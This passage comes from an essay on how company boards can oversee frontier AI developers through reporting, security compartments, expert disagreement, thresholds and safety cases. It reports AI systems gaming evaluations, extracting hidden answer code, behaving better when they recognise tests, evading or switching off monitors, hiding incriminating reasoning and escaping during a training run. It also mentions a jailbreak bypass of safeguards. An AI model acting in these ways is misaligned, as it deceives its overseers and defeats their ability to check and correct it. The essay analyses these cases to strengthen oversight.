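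A later incident shows how a short, accurate report can mislead. When an agent escaped during a training run on September 20, OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert 3 minutes later. California alleges that the run then continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. A director told only about the detection and review times would probably have assumed that the run stopped soon afterwards.

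The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even a government with subpoena powers has had trouble obtaining the full list. Directors start from a better position because they can make an executive's job depend on providing it.

### What a board can demand, and what it cannot detect

Directors can ask for the raw results. Hardly any director will read thousands of transcripts, but a committee can have someone pick some at random and compare them with the summary. If 2 percent of the transcripts show behaviour that the summary leaves out, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The sample must be random, because a manager who chose the transcripts could avoid the damaging ones. Even a random sample will probably miss rare events. If only one transcript among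 5,000 records an attempt by the model to escape, a sample of 150 has a 3 percent chance of including it.

A list of the tests run and not run is quicker to read and may be more useful. Its value depends on when staff write it, because a list written after testing can omit an embarrassing test without the committee noticing. If evaluators send the committee their plan beforehand, they later have to give a result or an explanation for each planned test, and a test cut for lack of time appears as a gap. If OpenAI's board had received such a plan for GPT-4o, its members would have known before the release whether Florida's allegation was true. Listing the tests not run also requires someone to state in writing that the company does not know whether the model can do a particular thing. The committee can then order the test or accept the risk.

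Directors can learn some of what documents omit by talking to staff directly. At every meeting, a committee could speak with the head of evaluations without executives present, so that nobody has to request the conversation or looks disloyal for having it. It could also talk to some junior evaluators, since they see the runs. Asking them which result they trust least helps because that is harder to answer with reassurance than "Is the model safe?" These employees will have Aschenbrenner's story in mind unless the board must approve any attempt to discipline or dismiss them.

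Managers may become less frank with a board that constantly checks on them, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Staff may tidy their notes once they know a director might read them, or voice their doubts only in unrecorded conversations. If a committee demands to see the plan before every test, evaluators also have a reason to plan only the tests they are sure they can finish.

Directors can't uncover some problems by demanding more information. If nobody has thought of a test, it won't appear in the "not run" column. If everyone on the evaluation team shares a wrong assumption, private meetings with each of them will confirm it. If agents have switched off the monitoring, as OpenAI found that some of its own could, the raw records are incomplete, and a director who insists on seeing them will find nothing unusual.

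## Security compartments around weights and results

Even when the records are complete, security rules may keep directors from seeing them. Frontier developers restrict some work to small groups of staff so that competitors and foreign governments cannot steal it, and those groups may not include the directors.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The developer could not recall the weights, because the thief could keep making copies.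 RAND reports at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

RAND sorts a company's defences into five levels, according to the attackers they would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and the company's own disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups |
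| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5. A company that wants level 3 has to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, but the experts disagreed sharply about how far. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to about the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them would ease the conflict. At level 4 RAND adds vetting for investors and others in "positions of influence", presumably including directors.

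Research methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Weights take up terabytes on a few servers, whereas a valuable technique may fit into a few sentences. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the report said a technique could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A thief with enough computing power and skilled engineers could then use it in every later model.

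Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the risk of theft generally grows with the number of people who work with a technique. They mention slides for company leaders among the places where a technique may be written down, so a board paper can also be a security problem.

### How a compartment differs from confidentiality

A security compartment keeps people outside it from learning the information at all. Directors outside it may not have heard the project's name or know who works on it, so they have no reason to suspect there is anything to ask about, and their right to inspect the company's records is of little use. By contrast, a director who learns a trade secret in a board meeting must keep it confidential but can still ask questions about it and take it into account when voting.

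OpenAI further restricted which staff could see sensitive work in the year or so before July 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more closely. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a practice called "information tenting", which let employees enter only the projects for which they had specific clearance. Staff working on the model that became o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security and denied that a specific incident had caused them.

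City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that even senior staff could not see into each other's projects, and that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Senior employees who do not know what a neighbouring team is doing cannot brief the board on its work. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors also needed clearance for each project. At least one director, Paul Nakasone of the SSC, knows such systems well because he is a retired general.

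Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an invented company. One team has found a cheaper way to train models, and Dr Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how the method depends on the training data. At level 2, her manager asks the first team's leader, who sends a summary instead of the full method. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword. Someone with clearance writes a summary that leaves out the technique itself, and a monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 5, Dr Chen does not know who works in the other compartment, so her request has to go through an administrative office.

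A director would have a harder time than Dr Chen, because a director needs answers from every team, not just one answer from one team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat requests to many compartments as a possible sign of spying, but a conscientious director would make such requests. At level 5, the director also couldn't learn about the work from chance hallway conversations, because staff may not discuss it outside their secure area.

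Compartments are meant to reduce the number of people who have the whole picture, but a board needs at least one person who has it. Suppose one team finds that a new training method makes a model's written reasoning harder to follow, and another finds that agents in a different project are trying to evade their monitors. Each team might reasonably think its own finding is manageable. Together, the findings mean that the agents are becoming harder to monitor just as they need more monitoring, but only someone who has heard from both teams could work that out.

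### What a director needs to see

Most of what thieves want is of little use to a director.

| Information | Does a director need it? | A safer way to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost never | A demonstration, or a test by someone the board trusts |
| Training method | Sometimes | One or two committee members read about it on company premises |
| Safety test results | Usually | Full results on a company device, without working attacks |
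| Names of the staff who produced them | Usually | A list of projects and the people responsible |

Nobody can read the weights, so a director would learn nothing from a copy. The training method matters when it changes how far the company can trust its safeguards. If OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's reasoning, the committee has to know when a new method makes that reasoning unreadable. It usually needs to know only this effect and can leave the other details of the method to the engineers.

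A company can avoid most of the difficulty that compartments create for directors if it draws them around the weights and methods and leaves the safety results outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define the insights worth protecting as techniques that make AI systems better, and few safety results fit that definition. Some safety results are still sensitive, such as the records of hacking tests, and a competitor may learn from a sudden jump in a score that a particular approach is worth copying.

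Part of the difficulty remains, because a director needs help from someone who has seen the original to check a summary that omits the method. An expert such as Zico Kolter may also need to know how engineers trained a model before judging whether a test of it was adequate.

Security staff mainly object that every added reader adds risk. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the secret in a year, whether through betrayal, carelessness or a hacked phone. If these chances are independent, n people will keep the secret for the year with probability 0.995ⁿ. Outside directors may be a greater risk than staff because they have other employers, travel often and use their own devices, so the table also shows the probability if each director is five times as likely to leak.

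| Who has access | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 30 employees | 14 percent |
| 30 employees and 5 directors who are equally careful | 16 percent |
| 30 employees and 5 riskier directors | 24 percent |
| 500 employees | 92 percent |
| 500 employees and 5 riskier directors | 93 percent |

The rates are invented, but the comparison shows that the objection is stronger when few people have access. Adding five careless directors to a circle of 30 makes a leak much more likely, and a security team would be right to resist it. When 500 employees can already read a test result, withholding it from five directors protects almost nothing. Small circles can admit one committee member and keep most of their security, since even a riskier member raises the chance of a leak only from 14 to 16 percent.

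A board can also ask for a register of compartments that lists each one's codeword, the person in charge, whether the work involves a dangerous ability or a change to safeguards, and which directors have access. Directors would then know there is something to ask about, without the register revealing any methods. Whoever fills it in could still describe a worrying project in bland terms, so a director with access would have to compare some of the entries with the work itself.

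Tight security also doesn't have to stop employees from reporting problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2, below the level where formal compartments begin.

### How US defence contractors exclude directors

Companies that do secret work for the US government have long had directors who may not see it. *§ 117.7 Procedures*, in the federal rules for contractors that hold classified information (32 CFR part 117), covers anyone with authority to influence or decide matters affecting the company's management. The government agency that supervises the contractor's security can require these people to get clearance, or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, expressly mentions directors and requires the company to designate each excluded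 person by name.

To exclude someone under the defence rule, the contractor's governing board must pass a resolution and send the agency a copy. The board must affirm that the person will not need or have access to the information and that the company can effectively keep it from them. The board can also exclude someone from only the higher levels of secrecy, so a director may see Secret material but not Top Secret. When someone joins the key management, the company must report whether they are cleared, excluded or waiting for a decision.

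An excluded director can still oversee everything that is not classified, such as the company's finances, executive pay and performance, and its other contracts. The contractor must also inspect its own security at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify that the other key managers have been briefed on the results. An excluded director could therefore ask whether the inspection found problems and whether managers have fixed them, though presumably without hearing classified details.

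The Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor's senior manager to stay "fully informed" of its classified operations, and the manager cannot delegate accountability for them. Government officials review the contractor's security and may arrive unannounced. Employees who do not trust the company's own channels can use federal hotlines.

An AI developer could adopt some of this without doing classified work. The most useful part is the resolution, because directors who vote to exclude a colleague know that restricted information exists and who will see it instead. The board doesn't know even this much when a company simply never tells a director about a project.

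But the defence arrangement would suit the SSC badly. The board also has to affirm that the excluded person's position would not enable them to "adversely affect" policies or practices in the performance of classified contracts, so the rule allows the exclusion only of people who have little influence over the secret work. Members of the SSC can halt a model's release, and without the relevant information they could block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. A company could reasonably exclude a director who handles only its accounts from a project on dangerous abilities, but some of the people who decide on the release need access to it.

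A defence contractor's customer knows what the secret work is, so cleared Pentagon officials can judge a missile even if the contractor's directors understand nothing about it. But when an AI developer puts its own research in a compartment, there may be nobody outside the company who can judge it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how unclear it can become whom employees may tell about restricted information. By October 1 the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

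The researchers gave their own accounts a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In posts that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes, he said the company had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

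Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email inbox. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC and two other groups. They denied being the source of a press article about new model designs whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They also wrote that their contact with outsiders was "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported. According to the letter, Balesni had the support of board members and executives for his work on keeping models easy to monitor, kept his managers informed,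 and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI stood by the dismissals the next day. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Balesni maintained that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

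The public cannot settle this from two incompatible accounts, one of which leaves out its main allegation. OpenAI's directors are much better placed because they can read the investigation's file and ask each other who discussed what with Balesni. If the SSC has not done so, it is relying on managers' word about the dismissal of people who wrote to it directly.

Neither side has said that the researchers were fired for speaking to directors, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI punishes employees for doing so. But if the researchers' claim about board members is true and they broke no rule, an employee can lose their job over work that a director supports. If the claim is true and OpenAI is also right about the breach, directors were encouraging someone without knowing that he was breaking the company's rules. In both cases, the employee could not reliably infer what he was free to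 share from a director's interest in a subject.

In a compartment, fewer employees know of a problem, and those who are unsure of the rules are likely to say less. Suppose five people know of a problem and each has an independent 30 percent chance of mentioning it to a director. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If a compartment cuts the five to two, the chance falls to 51 percent. If uncertainty about the rules then lowers each person's chance to 10 percent, it falls to 19 percent.

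The directors may also have lost useful sources such as Korbak, who could have told the committee how far METR's investigators had got and what they were finding hard to establish. A written report might omit both.

In a letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to the newsletter thezvi. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A similar rule for directors could name the committee members to whom any employee may report a safety concern, whatever compartment it comes from, and explain how to do so securely. The rule would have to be narrow, because if speaking to a director protected employees against every charge, someone who had leaked secrets could escape discipline by emailing the board first.

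### When the government holds the evidence

On June 12, 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Some headlines described the directive as an order to shut the models down.

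The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (AM.ee, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had until then told it about the bypass only orally. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company called the action disproportionate.

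An Anthropic director who wanted to know that evening whether Fable 5 was dangerous could have asked the managers for everything they had and still not learned why the government had acted. The managers did not know either, which made this different from the usual information gap between managers and directors. Officials may have had evidence that they did not show Anthropic, or they may have had nothing beyond the demonstration. The managers could not tell the board which was the case, and neither inspecting the company's records nor appointing a new chief executive would have helped.

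Anthropic had good evidence of its own. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and that none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) quotes the company calling the bypass "a narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A director could check that claim by having an independent expert repeat the demonstration, but the check would cover only what officials had chosen to show.

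A board can prepare for such an order by agreeing in advance with the government on a director who may receive a classified briefing. That director would need a security clearance and probably could not share the evidence with colleagues who lack one. The other directors would then have to decide whether to challenge the order based on what that director could tell them, which is that the concern was serious but not why.

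The order barred all foreign nationals from the two models, so a director who was a foreign national could not lawfully have tried Fable 5, even to see the disputed bypass firsthand.

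## Safety evidence that experts read differently

Even a director with access to every compartment and the skill to understand its contents would find experts who disagree about the same evidence. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Few people can have read more of OpenAI's safety evidence than Robinson, so a lack of access hardly explains the disagreement.

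More access, time or training reduces the other difficulties a director faces, but Robinson had all three and still faced disagreement among experts. Disagreement also differs from shared ignorance, because the director gets several answers from competent people instead of none.

Experts may disagree about a safety test because its result depends on how they score it, because the model may have detected that it was being tested, or because they have different ideas of what would prove a model safe.

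### One model with three scores

In June 2026 METR, the organisation that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, evaluated an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test had more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

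METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which Sol cheated.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
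| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The usual rule makes sense for someone asking whether the model can do a programmer's job. Someone who worries about AI agents breaking out of their test environments might prefer to count cheating as success, because they fear the ability to get round rules. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids this choice, but METR then had no data for several informative long tasks, which is partly why the range extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

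METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and the expertise to interpret it, but did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other OpenAI test scores and the long-term trend in AI abilities that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. That judgment is reasonable, but another expert could accept all of METR's data and give the trend less weight.

Even if nobody had hidden anything, a director who saw only the usual figure of 11.3 hours would have thought Sol unremarkable, since that put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A board can require staff to report the result under each scoring rule that a competent evaluator might choose. The directors would then know how much the result depends on the rule, but someone would still have to decide which rule to use.

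### Tests that a model may recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because the model may then behave better than it would in use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. The researchers also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think they are being tested than when they do not.

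Optimistic experts can conclude that the training made the model more honest, and pessimistic ones can reply that it partly made the model better at noticing tests. Both may be right, and the 0.4 percent figure does not show how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

The problem persists in newer models. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. In September 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set limits that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a sensible precaution, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A fall in the recorded rate of test recognition could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic or that the model mentions its suspicions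 less often.

Tests also miss problems for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks. When staff began using it internally, it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This was the right response, but the failures also showed that the earlier tests had caught fewer problems than a director might have assumed.

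Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance, before testing, of having a dangerous tendency, such as sabotaging its own monitoring, and that the test never gives a false alarm. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have the tendency and 900 would not.

If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, 10 of them pass along with the 900 harmless ones. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous is then 10 in 910, or about 1 percent. If the test catches only 30 percent, 70 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 70 in 970, or about 7 percent. In general, with a catch rate of c,

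chance of danger after a pass = 0.1 × (1 − c) / (0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.9)

In both cases, the directors read "passed" in the board paper. If they would accept a 2 percent risk but not a 5 percent one, their decision depends on the catch rate, which they do not know and the evaluators may not either.

More tests add little evidence of safety if they all miss the same dangerous models. Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous, and each of ten tests catches 30 percent of those and passes every safe model. If each test misses models at random, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous. But a dangerous model that can recognise one of these tests can probably recognise the other nine. In the worst case, all ten miss the same 70 percent of dangerous models, and the risk stays at about 7 percent, the same as after one test. An evaluator who thinks the misses are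 random and one who thinks the model recognises the tests will therefore draw very different conclusions from the same ten passes.

Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training some models to have the tendency and counting how many the test finds. The sample has to be large, because a test that finds 9 out of 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. If it finds 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 82 to 95 percent, and the risk that a model has the tendency despite passing falls to between 0.5 and 2 percent. That is precise enough for many decisions. However, a tendency that researchers put into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and experts can disagree about how much easier.

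### What would count as proof

Developers also look for signs of danger in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to monitor if it writes that it intends to cheat than if it cheats without mentioning it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it reported that the model was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The same document says Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests.

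OpenAI thinks it can release Astra safely despite this. Most of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitors detect it. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors flagged 80 of them, while Astra received 40 flags. If the monitors still detected 80 percent of misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved in 50 tasks. If they detected only 40 percent, it misbehaved in 100, the same as Sol. OpenAI's other tests support the view that Astra misbehaves less, but the flags alone do not, at least if the monitors relied partly on the model's written reasoning.

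METR had raised this possibility before Astra's release. It found Sol's cheating and concealment reassuring in one respect, since a company that notices such faults would probably also notice worse ones. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection. So a drop in the number of flags could make one expert more confident and another more worried.

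No result could reassure a critic who treats many faults as evidence of misbehaviour and few faults as evidence of concealment. METR avoids this problem by saying what it would need to be reassured, which is deep access to the developer's internal systems. A director can ask any sceptic what they would need.

Some of the dispute about Astra was about how competitors would respond to it. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by its use of looped Transformers, a design that runs the same parts of the model repeatedly. They feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that even if OpenAI went no further,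 "others might". The two sides could agree on every measurement of Astra and still disagree about the release, because only one of them counts its effect on competitors as part of its safety.

Experts also differ on how strong the evidence must be. The US civil aviation regulator requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that no AI developer stated its risk tolerance this way. Developers instead set it implicitly through the safeguards they choose, so outsiders usually cannot tell how much risk a developer considers acceptable.

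The evidence for Astra is therefore inadequate by the standard used in aviation, though it may be quite good evidence that Astra is safer than Sol. Robinson wants AI laboratories to have the layers of protection found in nuclear plants and busy airports, and more tests of Astra would not show whether he is right.

### Whether more information would settle it

If two experts interpret the same kind of result in opposite ways, more results of that kind will not bring them to agree. A hundred more successful tests will encourage the expert who trusts the tests but will not persuade the one who thinks the model recognises them. This is the main reason to think a board cannot resolve expert disagreement by commissioning more reports.

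Researchers can sometimes narrow these disagreements by collecting a different kind of evidence. If METR wrote longer tasks that were harder to cheat on, the choice of scoring rule would matter less. Experiments with deliberately flawed models could narrow the disagreement about catch rates. The two groups of physicists who disagreed about sapphire crystals made a great deal of progress once they measured a crystal together. The only dispute that no experiment can settle is the one about how much risk is acceptable, because it is about values.

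Better experiments may still finish too late to be useful. A three-month experiment helps only if directors can wait that long to vote and the result also applies to the next model. New models now follow one another so quickly that both conditions are hard to meet.

However, the board may be able to postpone the vote. While OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August 2026, the company used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Outsiders do not know whether the evidence OpenAI had when it restarted the run would have convinced a doubter, but the company did treat the start date as something that could depend on evidence.

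Before agreeing to a delay, directors can ask each expert which result would change their mind. If both can name a result, and the experiment could produce it in a few weeks, waiting is probably worthwhile. If neither can, the delay is unlikely to settle anything.

### Deciding before the experts agree

Many disagreements do not need to be settled, because the right decision is the same whoever is correct. Suppose that releasing the model in the earlier example would bring $1 billion in benefits, and that an optimist puts the risk after testing at 1.1 percent and a pessimist at 7 percent. If the dangerous tendency would cause less than about $14 billion of harm, the benefit exceeds the expected loss even at the pessimist's figure. If it would cause more than about $91 billion, the expected loss exceeds the benefit even at the optimist's. The disagreement about the catch rate affects the decision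 only if the harm would fall between these two amounts.

This calculation needs estimates of the harm and the benefit, which experts will also dispute, but even very rough estimates can help. If the feared harm is a stolen password, the optimist and the pessimist can argue about catch rates after the release, but if it is a catastrophe costing trillions, even the optimist's 1 percent is too high.

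#### Thresholds fixed in advance

When the dispute does matter, a board can decide beforehand what result would stop a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

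Campos and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in pairs, one for the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and one for the protection, such as how often safeguards block an attack. If a model reaches the first threshold, its developer must meet the second. They suggest doing most of this work before the final training run, when nobody yet knows the result and a delay costs less.

The board also has to set the scoring rule in advance, because a manager who could choose it after seeing the results could choose the decision. If the board had decided to stop any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule but not under the other two.

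On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds. The first would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested measuring how far models have advanced using several tests, including perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

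Perplexity avoids METR's difficulty with cheating, but Pachocki accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

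A more serious objection to thresholds is that companies rewrite them under pressure. Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for a Critical model, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before they were added, and the advocates say OpenAI was improvising its safeguards. They also criticise the Frontier Governance Framework for omitting the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a Critical level. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

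Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. But the original pledge should have held under competitive pressure.

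A rule that nobody could change would be worse. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, long before 700 agents attacked another company. A board could let stricter rules take effect at once but apply looser ones only to models whose training has not begun. Managers could still argue for a looser rule, but it would not apply to any model they had already started training. This would not help if the directors gave in to the same competitive pressure.

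#### Safety cases with stated assumptions

A threshold covers only the dangers someone has chosen to measure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

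For a director, the main benefit is that a good safety case lists its assumptions. It might rest on these:

- The model did not recognise more than 5 percent of the tests.
- Monitors notice at least 80 percent of attempts to get round restrictions.
- Customers cannot remove the safeguards.

Two experts who disagree about whether the model is safe may agree about two of these three assumptions. The directors can then ask about the third, and they know which new fact would make the argument fail. For example, if staff find in June that monitors detect only 60 percent of attempts, the approval from March no longer stands.

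Safety cases cannot provide certainty. When Anthropic sketched some in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It also said a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages, which few outside directors will read.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before training a frontier model by reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities add complexity. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the training. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice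 president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but would ideally give the board and technical staff a veto too, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also doubts that completing every item on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. Under that wording, some decisions could be made without the SSC hearing about them. The SSC could ask to receive every safety case, or at least its list of assumptions, before the model moves to the next stage.

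#### A commissioned opposing review

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and even honest authors tend to look harder for evidence that supports it. OpenAI's September proposal calls for written dissents, in which staff imagine that training has gone wrong and explain why. The dissents are useful, but the staff who write them still work for the managers who want to train the model.

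A board could instead pay someone to write the best case against release and report directly to the directors. The reviewer needs time with the model and its developers, so the board has to appoint them well before the vote. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes assessments that OpenAI commissioned from Apollo in November. One examines whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts to subvert its developers, which is close to what experts dispute about Astra.

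A reviewer who is paid to object will always find an objection, so the board can make the review more useful by asking which assumption in the safety case is weakest, how likely it is to be false, and what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. The team that wrote the safety case should answer the same questions. If both sides then put the risk between 1 and 2 percent, their disagreement matters little. If one says 1 percent and the other 30, the directors at least know that the two sides are far apart and that averaging their estimates would hide this.

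#### Who has to prove what

If all this doesn't settle the dispute, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the evidence puts a model's risk somewhere between 1 and 7 percent, managers could release it under a rule that allows release unless someone shows the model is dangerous, but not under a rule that requires them to show first that the risk is below 2 percent.

OpenAI has adopted the stricter rule for alerts from its monitors about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On-call staff had no such rule when they let the hacking test continue on June 27. This rule makes the decision easier for a tired engineer at night, and for a director, because neither has to prove that something is wrong before work stops.

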